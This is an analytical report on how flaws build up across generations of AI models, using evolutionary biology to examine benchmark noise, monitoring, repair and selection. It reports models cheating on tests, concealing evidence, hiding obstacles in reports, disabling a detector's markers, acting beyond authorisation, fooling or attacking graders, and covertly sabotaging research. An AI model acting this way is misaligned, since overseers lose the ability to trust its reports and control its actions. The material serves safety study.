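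For inherited flaws, the type of test fault matters more than the total number of faults, because a test that checks too little lets an incomplete change through, while an overly strict test makes a good change look bad. In 9.4% of all the tasks, insufficient checking was the main fault the engineers named most often, whereas the agent review put the figure at 4.1%. This was the largest disagreement between the two reviews, which suggests that automated review was weakest at finding tests that can let flaws through.

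The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model could score only about 70% from sound tasks alone, so at least ten points of the best score came from broken tasks. Some of these passes may have been correct solutions that happened to match the tests' demands, but others probably were not. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

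The estimated error rate in a benchmark can also depend heavily on how closely people check it. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem, and a second review of a random sample found errors in about one in 20, according to Epoch AI. Elsewhere, Epoch AI put the share of faulty problems in the original release at 7%. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. By the time of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* a month later, Epoch AI had corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, 42% in total.

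The correction raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a page that reposts Epoch's announcements. This supports using imperfect tests for selection, because a developer choosing between candidates needs only the right order. But an imperfect test is much more likely to rank very different models correctly than two versions of the same model that differ by a point.

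Other widely used tests vary just as much in quality. The research institute Stanford HAI (2026) cites a review that found 2% of questions invalid in the mathematics portion of the MMLU benchmark and 42% in GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems.

Scores also depend on how much computing a developer allows per task. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that capability varies with the amount of computing, so a single number can't describe it, and that running several attempts in parallel makes at least one success more likely. Counting only the best attempt can hide a loss of reliability. If a change lowers a model's chance of solving a task from 50% to 40% per attempt, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds falls only from 99.9% to 99.4%.

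When a model cheats on a test, its result depends on how the cheating is scored. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had evaluated on the same agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

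| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The estimates differ by a factor of more than 20, although they come from the same attempts by the same model. Excluding the cheating attempts did not make the estimate robust, because it left no data for several of the longest tasks.

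### Small, untested and rewarded flaws

Some flaws are too small for tests to detect. Ohta's model of nearly neutral mutations covers these, and Kimura's formula gives approximately the right odds that such a flaw is kept if the standard error replaces 1/N. Muller's ratchet also applies to them in a chain of fine-tuned models, where each successor inherits its parent's weights as one block. Eigen's error threshold does not, because in his model selection acts reliably on every difference in fitness. The drift barrier also has a counterpart. When the remaining improvements are much smaller than the test noise, developers keep them about as often as harmless changes.

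Testing can also miss large flaws. If no test or reviewer detects a flaw, it does not affect which design the developer continues, so its s is zero however much harm it does later. For example, a change that makes a program easier to break into does not lower its score on a test that checks only whether the program works. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, a trait the company's routine pre-release tests did not measure.

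A flaw that the tests do not measure passes as easily as a harmless change, and a larger test of the same kind does not help. The nearly neutral model describes how such flaws spread but not the damage they do, because fitness in that model includes all the harm a mutation does, so a mutation with a selection coefficient (*s*) of zero is harmless. The nearest case in biology is damage to a function that an organism does not currently need, as in the laboratory populations of *E. coli* whose genomes decayed while their fitness rose. The harm shows only when conditions change, and releasing an AI system to the public can be such a change.

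Finally, some flaws raise the score, so selection spreads them, as it did with the grader that preferred answers mentioning goblins. Selection would also favour a model that had memorised benchmark answers or learned to read the hidden tests, if its developer did not notice. Stanford HAI reports research suggesting that models' rankings on Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, may partly reflect adaptation to the platform.

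More precise testing makes a developer more likely to keep flaws that raise the test score. Suppose a change makes the model no more capable but adds one point through undetected cheating. The developer keeps it 65% of the time using the 500-item test with independent runs, and 99.8% of the time using the paired 5,000-item test, which measures the one-point gain more precisely.

As in the goblin case, none of the three models of decay covers flaws that raise the score. Kimura's formula can describe how such a flaw spreads if s is positive, but the flaw then counts as an improvement. That would be correct for an organism, since biologists define fitness by the number of offspring. A developer, however, wants something other than the score itself, and the flaw lies in the difference between the two.

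### Repeated, targeted and automated testing

Developers can do several things that natural selection cannot, which considerably weakens the comparison with drift. They can repeat a test as often as their budget allows. Making 64 attempts per problem, as OpenAI did, would cut the noise from luck in the answers to one eighth. In the 500-item example, the standard error of the difference would fall from 2.5 points to 0.3, and a change that lowers the score by one point would pass less than once in a thousand times. But repeating the test would not reveal a flaw that appears only outside those 500 items.

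Developers can also compare a new model with one many generations older. If they test 100 changes that each lower the score by 0.1 points, about 48 pass and together lower it by 4.8 points. Testing each change separately would not reliably reveal any of these flaws, but a comparison with the starting version would probably reveal their combined effect. However, real improvements accumulate over the same period, so the total score may rise while the 48 flaws remain. A developer would have to compare scores on separate skills, where improvements elsewhere cannot offset a decline.

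Targeted tests give the greatest advantage. Suppose a change doubles the share of answers that contain an unwanted behaviour from 1% to 2%. On a general test of 5,000 items, run independently for each version, this lowers the score by at most one point, and the change passes about 11% of the time. If the developer instead counts the behaviour in 5,000 answers from each version, the expected counts are 50 and 100, with a standard error of about 12 for the difference. The flawed version then looks better only about once in 50,000 comparisons. The targeted count is more precise because it leaves out the noise from the 20% of items that the model fails for other reasons. A new test can raise a flaw's s from almost zero to a large value within a day, while a population of organisms has to wait for its environment to change.

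But someone must suspect a flaw before they can test for it. Automated review makes it cheaper to search for flaws that nobody has described, and Epoch's AI-assisted review found far more errors than its earlier expert checks suggested. OpenAI likewise argues that stronger models can inspect tests and solutions in depth at a scale that was previously too costly. The 30,000 agents at Anthropic add little to N, but they could run and check a great many tests.

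Anthropic already uses automation on this scale to monitor the agents. In August 2026, according to Mint, a monitor screened more than a billion agent decisions before the agents carried them out, and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review and passes about 50 of them to people. These systems look for dangerous behaviour, including behaviour that develops gradually across several agents, but they don't test whether the next model has inherited a flaw. Automated reviewers also make most of the judgments, and they may miss the same things as the agents they check if they run on similar models.

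Monitoring can also favour flaws that evade it. METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI had detected and reported it, which suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. But in some reported incidents the model tried to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence, and METR saw it reason about the evaluation environment. METR therefore writes that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer visible faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

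Suppose 10% of candidates cheat in ways that a monitor always detects and another 1% in ways that it never detects. If the developer discards every candidate caught cheating, about 1.1% of the remaining candidates still cheat, all undetected. If the developer also trains models until the monitor stops flagging them, some that cheated detectably may learn to cheat undetectably. METR credits OpenAI with not training against the model's *chain of thought*, its written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on the model to conceal its intentions.

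METR thinks traditional testing before release cannot show whether a model has become better behaved or only better at evading monitors, because finding out requires deep access to a company's internal systems. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed outside evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

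## Saved versions, repair and mixing in AI development

In Muller's ratchet, a population that loses its fittest class cannot get it back, and its lineages never mix. AI developers can avoid both conditions. They can store every version of a model's weights and code and restore any of them exactly, which reverses such a loss if someone notices the flaw and the old version is still worth having. They can also repair a flaw with further training or adopt improvements from other lineages.

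### Two withdrawn models

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that was *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had tested several changes separately, including a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI then combined them in one model. Its early assessment was that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. If so, the harm came from an interaction between changes (epistasis), and no test of a single change would have revealed it.

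The combined model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update because of the users' reactions. The launch finished on a Friday. By Sunday the fault was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time. The company has since decided to add sycophancy tests to its release process.

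OpenAI found faults in GPT-6.1 Astra before release. It had planned to launch the model in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it would not. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at completing complex tasks and less likely to stop short, but that it also carried on without asking the user's permission, sometimes with outside tools or services that could be unsafe, and described its own actions less reliably. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

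The gain and the fault may have arrived together by coincidence, as in hitchhiking, or they may have the same cause, since a model that learns to push past obstacles may also push past the limits its user has set. If they have the same cause, recombination could not separate them, which would fit Jain's description of the balance between them as difficult to find. The fault also reversed recent progress, since OpenAI had reported that the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

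Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI would keep the same base model for later GPT-6 models, look for the root cause, and use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. If the fault arose in training after the base model, returning to the base model removes it. If it was already in the base model, or in graders or data that OpenAI reuses, the new training has to repair it.

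OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. GPT-6.1 also gave unreliable accounts of its actions, but this resemblance is weak evidence of inheritance, because similar training could produce the same fault twice and OpenAI may have used a different base model. The blogger also argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests are likely to become more misleading over time and the challenge is likely to grow. That is plausible, but the scores alone can't confirm it.

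### When an old version is worth restoring

In both cases OpenAI found the flaw within one generation, so going back cost little. The cost rises the longer a flaw stays hidden. Suppose each generation improves a design by a fraction g, and after t generations the developer discovers a flaw that lowers the design's value by a fraction c. The saved version from before the flaw is better than the current one only if

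(1 − c)(1 + g)^t < 1

With gains of 10% per generation, the flaw must be at least this costly:

| Generations before discovery | Smallest flaw that justifies going back |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 5 | 38% |
| 10 | 61% |

Version control lets a developer undo a single code edit, so the developer does not always have to choose between the two versions as they stand. With weights, the developer has to return to a saved point and repeat the later training, which takes time and computing power. Either way, someone must first work out which step caused the flaw. The developer also has to estimate c, which is hard for a fault such as deception, whose worst effects may come much later.

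### A coding agent with an archive of its ancestors

The clearest experiment on saved versions is the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, *Darwin Gödel Machine*, 2025), a system built from a coding agent that rewrites its own program. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, a theoretical system that changes its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues replaced them with tests. The agent's language model stays fixed, and only the program around it evolves.

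The archive starts with one agent, which has a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. Each iteration then has three steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive. High scores raise an agent's chance of selection, and each working child it already has lowers it.
2. A second model reads records of the parent's failed attempts and proposes one improvement. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code.
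3. The system tests the child on ten programming tasks, and on up to 200 if it does well. Any child that can still edit code enters the archive, however low its score.

The rule for picking parents gives weak agents a real chance of being chosen. An agent that solves 50% of tasks is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that solves 20%, if neither has children. Once the better agent has four working children and the weaker one still has none, the better agent is only about twice as likely to be picked.

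After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks drawn from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions that lacked one part of the system. For Polyglot, the comparison uses a smaller set of tasks, on which the first agent scored 14.0%.

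| Version | How it picks the parent | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Any archived agent, better ones more often | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent only | Always the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Fixed editor | As in the full system, but the first agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | Always the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive, the system is in effect a mutation-accumulation line, and it gained three points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot. But this comparison exaggerates the value of saved ancestors, because removing the archive also removes selection by score. A version that keeps selection by always picking the best agent closes about 17 of the 27 points on SWE-bench between the version without an archive and the full system. The remaining ten points come from returning to agents that were not the best at the time.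 The final agent's ancestors include two that scored lower than their parents, and a rule that always picks the top scorer would have passed over both.

The ten-point difference is uncertain. Even with 200 tasks behind each score, it is only about two standard errors. Zhang and colleagues also repeated only the full system's Polyglot run, which averaged 40.7% over three runs with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The advantage over the version without an archive is much too large for test noise to explain.

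An archive also keeps flaws that the test rewards. In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop the agent's language model from making up the results of commands it had never run. Their detector relied on markers that the program recorded whenever the agent really used a tool. One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after two changes because its new code no longer recorded the markers, even though the instructions forbade changing them. Another agent scored 1.67 with a partial but honest solution. A developer who restored the highest scorer from this archive would have picked the agent that cheated. However, the archive recorded every change, so the cheating was easy to trace.

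Later systems build on this design. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its descendants' performance as well as its own score. This could expose a flaw that only does harm in later generations, if the benchmark measures that harm. The system in *Hyperagents* (2026) keeps the archive but lets agents rewrite the procedure that produces their successors. A flaw in that procedure would act like a mutator, because it could raise the rate of new flaws in every descendant.

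### Repairing known flaws

Repair keeps the current version and trains the flaw out of it, so the developer does not lose later improvements. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents can do this work. They chose ten flaws that public benchmarks already measure:

| Flaw | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a correct answer to agree with the user |
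| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request in disguise |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage it does not need |
| Deception | Asserts under pressure what it knows to be false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group determine what it writes |
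| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each flaw, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes and received a score. The score combined three to five benchmarks, and a method had to improve every one of them to score above zero. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. They also hid another benchmark from the agents to check that a repair worked beyond the tests the agents were optimising for.

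The top-scoring method for each of the ten flaws beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The selected methods also kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Agents that optimised for only one benchmark did not find a repair that generalised, so a developer who knows a flaw only through a single test may improve the test result without repairing the flaw.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the flaws. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after a test, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

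Another of their experiments more closely resembles repair within a lineage. Claude Sonnet 5 had to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 training examples and reached 65% on an automated audit of all ten flaws, compared with 72% for the released model.

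Chen and colleagues found 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 methods proposed by agents. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score from noise. None of the 39 ended up among the methods the researchers reported, but they note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

All of this requires a known flaw and a benchmark for the agents to improve on. Chen and colleagues list unknown or rare failures as the first way in which automated repair could go wrong. They suggest training a model on the records of earlier generations to predict the next one's flaws. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry more about research that no benchmark can check. Systematic errors in such research may escape both the agents and their human supervisors, and developers may wrongly conclude that the next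 system is safe.

A repair may also fail to last. Like a compensatory mutation, it can offset a flaw without removing the cause, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether their gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. Repairing one flaw can also worsen another, so they had Sonnet 5 treat all ten flaws together.

### Mixing between lineages

Flaws and improvements can pass from one developer's models to another's through merged weights, training on another model's outputs, and published methods. Recombination can repair a genome by producing some offspring without either parent's flaws. There is little direct evidence on whether mixing does the same for AI systems.

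*Model merging* usually averages the weights of two or more models. If a flaw is a pattern in the weights of one model, averaging that model with a clean one leaves half the pattern in the result. Recombination would give some offspring the whole flaw and others none of it, and selection could then favour the clean ones. Merging is closer to *blending inheritance*, the abandoned theory that offspring are intermediate between their parents. Behaviour does not change in proportion to the weights, though, so half a pattern might cause much less than half the harm, or nearly all of it. Merging also works best between models fine-tuned from the same base model, and averaging cannot remove a flaw that all of them inherited from it.

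Training on another model's outputs, called *distillation*, can pass on flaws as well as skills. The goblin habit reached GPT-5.5 partly through texts written by earlier models, and texts from another company's model could pass on a habit in the same way. OpenAI strengthened GPT-6.2's protections against unauthorised distillation, according to thezvi, so it evidently sees copying by outsiders as a real possibility. Chen and colleagues banned distillation from stronger models in their experiment so that any gain would come from the agent's own method.

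There is better evidence that improvements in code can move between lineages. A program can be separated cleanly from a model's weights, much like genes on different chromosomes. Zhang and colleagues took the best program their system had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ran it with other language models. On SWE-bench, it raised the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19.0% to 59.5% and that of o3-mini from 23.0% to 33.0%. But the program that evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini added only 1.3 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

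Shared methods can also make lineages more alike. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods that Chen and colleagues' agents proposed trained the model on its own corrected answers, an approach from the published literature. On power seeking, 95% came from the same family of training methods. Sharing seemed to help in the short run. The agents closed 23.3% of the gap to a perfect score when they had a forum for reading each other's results and 17.1% when they didn't, though each condition was a single run.

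A popular training method with a side effect that nobody measures could give many lineages the same flaw. Suppose that five companies each choose a training method, and that any method has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw. If they choose independently, the chance that all five lineages are flawed is 1 in 100,000. If they all adopt the same method, it is 1 in 10. The average number of flawed lineages is 0.5 in both cases, but with a shared method there may be no clean lineage left to compare with or borrow from.

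Developers can deliberately keep their methods diverse. In two further runs, Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a model judged sufficiently novel. These runs matched or beat the ordinary runs on the benchmarks the agents were optimising for. In the separate audit, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

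## A mathematical model of self-designing AI

The three models of decay treat harmful changes as accidents. In April 2026 Kenneth Harris published *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, which models lineages whose members design their own successors. In this model, each AI system proposes its successors, and people decide how much computing each system gets, which determines how many descendants it has.

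### A one-way tree of designs

Harris calls each AI system a program. Program n has fitness fₙ and proposes program m as its successor with probability Qₘₙ. If xₙ is the share of program n in the population and f̄ is mean fitness, the share of program m in the next generation is

x′ₘ = Σₙ Qₘₙ fₙ xₙ / f̄

Baake and Gabriel describe mutation and selection with an equation of the same form, but the possible changes differ. Mutations in DNA are roughly reversible, so a genome can return to an earlier state. In Harris's model, the possible designs form a tree in which every program has one parent and no path leads back to an earlier program. Even an unchanged copy counts as a new program, one generation further down the tree.

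In biology, Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection describes conditions under which mean fitness rises, but in a tree of designs it need not rise. The simplest tree is a single line, in which each program proposes exactly one successor. Selection cannot act without alternatives, so fitness depends only on how the successors are designed. If each successor is 1% less fit than its predecessor, fitness falls towards zero. The three complete models that Anthropic trained one after another in 2026 nearly formed such a line, except that people chose the changes and could go back.

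### Why a lineage's prospects cannot improve

Harris measures the long-run success of a program by its *lineage exponent*. Start with one unit of the program, let Z(s) be the total amount of its descendants after s generations, and take

g = lim Z(s)^(1/s) as s grows without limit

The exponent is the geometric average of the factors by which the lineage multiplies each generation. If the mean fitness of the descendants alternates between 1 and 4, the exponent is 2. For some lineages the average never settles, for example when fitness switches between 1 and 2 and each spell lasts far longer than all the earlier ones together. Harris then uses the highest and lowest values that the average keeps returning to.

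A descendant's exponent can never be higher than its ancestor's, because the descendant's lineage is part of the ancestor's. If a very successful branch starts as a thousandth of a program's descendants, the whole lineage is always at least as large as that branch. The branch's small initial share does not affect its long-run growth rate, since the thousandth root of 1/1,000 is already 0.993 and higher roots are even closer to 1.

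Fitness itself can rise from parent to child. In one of Harris's examples, every program has two equally likely successors, one fitter and one less fit. Fitness starts at 1, the first change is worth 1/2, the next 1/4, then 1/8 and so on:

| Changes so far | Fitness | Lineage exponent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 |
| Better | 1.5 | 2 |
| Worse | 0.5 | 1 |
| Better, then worse | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Worse, then better | 0.75 | 1 |

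After a bad first step, a lineage can never have a fitness above 1, even if every later step is an improvement. The population share of every lineage with a bad step anywhere in its history goes to zero. The loss is as irreversible as a click of Muller's ratchet, but it does not lower the fitness of the population, because lineages that kept their full potential replace the others. This replacement cannot happen when there is only a single line of descent.

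### Two conditions that protect fitness

The first condition, *η-preservation*, is that every program has a probability of at least η of proposing a successor at least as fit as itself. A program could meet it by nominating itself with that probability. Let f* be the upper limit of the fitness that any reachable program can have. Harris proves that the long-run geometric mean of the population's fitness is then at least

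η f*

Among the descendants of a program with fitness f, those reached without any drop in fitness from parent to child multiply by at least ηf each generation. Since some programs have fitness arbitrarily close to f*, this guarantees a growth factor arbitrarily close to ηf*. The bound weakens as η falls. If f* is 2, it is 1.8 when η is 0.9 but only 0.2 when η is 0.1.

Mean fitness may still never settle. Harris constructs a main line of programs with a fitness of 1. A share η of their successors stays on the line, and the rest go into side branches, which have zero fitness in even generations and some lower positive fitness in odd ones. With η = 0.5 and a side-branch fitness of 0.5, mean fitness eventually alternates between 0.4 and 0.625 forever. Its geometric mean is 0.5, the guaranteed minimum.

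The second condition, *η-locking*, is stricter. Every program must have a probability of at least η of producing a *locked* copy, which has the same fitness and only ever produces further locked copies. If fitness also has an upper limit, mean fitness converges to f*, and almost the whole population ends up close to it. The proof picks any threshold a slightly below f* (and above (1 − η)f*) and divides the population into locked copies fitter than a and everything else:

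1. Some reachable program is fitter than a. Its locked copies multiply by more than a each generation, and none of them ever leaves the first group.
2. Programs in the second group with a fitness of a or less multiply by at most a.
3. Fitter programs in the second group are not yet locked, so they send at least a share η of their successors to the first group. What they leave behind multiplies by at most (1 − η)f*, which is less than a.

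The first group therefore outgrows the second. Since this holds for every such threshold, mean fitness must approach f*, even if no program ever reaches it, as when successive designs have fitnesses of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on.

The theorem describes the population's eventual state but not how long the population takes to reach it. Suppose f* is 2, a is 1.9 and the best locked line has a fitness of 1.95. If that line starts as a millionth of the population, the argument guarantees it a majority only after about 530 generations, far more than any AI lineage has had.

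Without an upper limit on fitness, locking protects much less. In another of Harris's examples, each new design is so much fitter than the last that its offspring vastly outnumber all earlier locked copies. If 10% of those offspring are locked copies and 10% continue the line, about 80% of the systems in every generation have a fitness of zero, even though mean fitness grows without limit.

### Copying by choice

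The quantity ηf resembles σQ in Eigen's model, where σ is the fitness of the best type and Q is the share of its copies that are perfect. This comparison is an interpretation, not one of Harris's results. In both models, a fit type persists only if enough of its offspring keep its fitness. Suppose a design with a fitness of 10 passes it on to 10% of its successors and the rest are worthless. Its numbers multiply by 1 each generation, so a design with a fitness of 2 whose successors are all equally fit will replace it, an effect called survival of the flattest. Something like an error threshold therefore remains under η-preservation alone.

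Locking removes the error threshold. The 10% of successors that are locked copies multiply by the full 10 in every later generation, so they win however small η is. Eigen's molecules cannot lock, because every generation has to be copied with the same fidelity Q. A computer file copies almost perfectly, so η depends on how often developers let the current system compete unchanged with its proposed successors. Locking requires no foresight, since a system that cannot tell a good successor from a bad one can still propose itself.

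An archive of earlier agents, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, only partly achieves locking, which also requires that the old copy keep receiving resources in proportion to its fitness and that its fitness stay the same.

### Selection for deception

Fitness is whatever earns a program more computing, which may differ from its value to people. Harris shows that if the average value of programs is a bounded, continuous function of their fitness, then expected value converges to the value of programs at f*. This result is reassuring only if the fittest programs are also good. It gives no protection where a single bad program could cause a catastrophe, because bad programs can keep appearing in ever smaller numbers.

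Harris then treats fitness as the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate the program. He assumes that the two evolve independently, so a deceptive program is neither more nor less likely to design a capable successor. Under locking and with limited fitness, selection drives both to their maximum. If capability can contribute at most 10 and deception at most 1, total fitness reaches 11 only when both are at their highest. Before then, a program with a capability of 9 and full deception is fitter than an honest one with a capability of 9.5.

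The result depends on the independence assumption. If deception used up resources that a program needs for useful work, no program could reach both maxima. Selection would then favour the combination with the highest sum, whether it included little deception or a lot.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes a more relaxed view of selection on AI than Harris does. It argues that organisms evolved to be selfish because they competed for resources, whereas people select AI systems for being useful, which makes them submissive and inclined to flatter. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because Harris's model would treat flattery that wins over an evaluator like deception, since it raises fitness without raising capability.

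### Would objective tests help?

Harris suggests allocating resources by automated criteria, such as scores on task benchmarks, instead of human judgement. He expects programs to exploit those criteria too, but selection would no longer favour deceiving people in particular.

An objective test can be incomplete, however, and selection will then favour whatever it leaves out or rewards by mistake. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, calculated the effect in a model where agents generate variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best. A lineage divides its members between two actions, only one of which succeeds in each generation. If the first succeeds 60% of the time, the lineage grows fastest when 60% of its members choose it. If the evaluator wrongly rewards a share of 80%, the lineage converges on 80%, and its long-run growth factor per generation is about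 10% below the maximum. Generating more variants only makes it converge on the wrong share sooner, while its measured performance keeps improving. Selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the error, but perhaps slowly.

Agents have also attacked automated graders. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes an OpenAI evaluation in which roughly 1,200 agents spent much of their activity trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them. About 700 of the agents took part in breaking into the company Hugging Face. This doesn't contradict Harris's narrow claim, since the agents targeted a grader and not a person, but it would be rash to assume that skill at fooling graders works only on graders.

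Removing human judgement could also remove selection for helpfulness. In Lo and Zhao's second model, copies of an AI system share weights and infrastructure, so they can all fail together and may need people to restore them. If people preferentially restore systems that have helped them, selection can favour helpfulness even though helping uses up resources. This works only if people can tell which systems helped and the systems still depend on people. Penalties have to be strong enough to make self-serving behaviour unattractive, but not so strong that systems do better by evading them than by complying.

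### What the model leaves out

Harris calls his model extremely simplified. In it, programs do not communicate, form coalitions or respond to what people do, and they cannot change how they design successors based on how the population is doing. The tree also rules out recombination, merged codebases and partial reuse of earlier systems, all of which AI developers can use.

The equation is also deterministic. It tracks shares of the population as exact numbers, with no effective population size or genetic drift, so neither Muller's ratchet nor the drift of nearly neutral mutations can occur. It has no test noise, because resources follow fitness exactly. A developer who compares two candidates on a 500-item test knows their fitness much less precisely than the people in Harris's model do.

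### Can a designer avoid its own flaws?

Directed change should be less dangerous than random change because a designer, unlike a cell making a copying error, can predict that a change will do harm and leave it out. Goyal and colleagues found that a ratchet can stop when only a percent or two of mutations are beneficial, a share that any competent engineer should easily exceed. Lo and Zhao find that agents that direct their own search also adapt faster than lineages that only pass on what they have learned and lineages that rely on natural selection alone, provided the agents learn effectively enough. The gain from generating n variants grows roughly as 2 ln n for the easiest problems, so a thousand variants add about three times as much as ten, but it approaches a ceiling for hard problems.

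A designer avoids only the harm it can recognise, and it may have the same blind spots when it checks its work. Suppose a system introduces ten flaws per generation, two of which it cannot recognise, and each review removes 90% of the flaws the reviewer can recognise. If the system reviews its own work, an average of 2.8 flaws remain after one review and 2.01 after three. If independent reviewers can recognise all ten, an average of one flaw remains after one review and 0.01 after three. These numbers are invented, but a Claude reviewer does check every change to a codebase that Claude mostly writes. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught a third of the bugs behind past incidents, but the estimate doesn't show how many of the others it would have missed because it shares the author's blind spots.

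Selection can remove random mutations more easily than a designer's habitual mistakes. A copying error arises independently of the selection that later acts on it, and it usually affects one individual among many. A designer's habitual mistake can appear in every candidate, which leaves no candidate without it to select.

### Would an AI system build a successor at all?

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a capable AI designer might foresee so much danger in building a successor that it refuses to do so. A more capable successor may have different goals from its maker and be better at achieving them, which is the same threat that highly capable AI poses to people. When Salib writes about what AI systems want or fear, he means that systems that pursue goals will act as if they had such attitudes.

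Giving the successor the same training objective does not solve this, because systems often learn goals that only correlated with the reward during training. Salib cites a program rewarded for opening chests in a game where keys were always scarce. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys. A system that learned to value bending metal into paper clips could train a successor on the same objective, and the successor might learn to value casting them instead.

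Whether a system pauses depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: recognising this risk, improving AI, and passing its own goals on to an improved system. Salib expects them in that order, since most people can grasp the risk, few can advance AI research and nobody has solved the last problem. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at about human ability, at least if the systems help decide whether it continues. The rapid progress of 2026 does not refute this, because people still decided which models to build.

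Refusal would lengthen generations, so there would be fewer chances for flaws to enter. Salib also imagines a case that would be worse for a lineage, in which AI systems covertly obstruct human-led research by corrupting data, adding bugs to code and producing illusory results. Those flaws would also be directed changes, made to escape notice.

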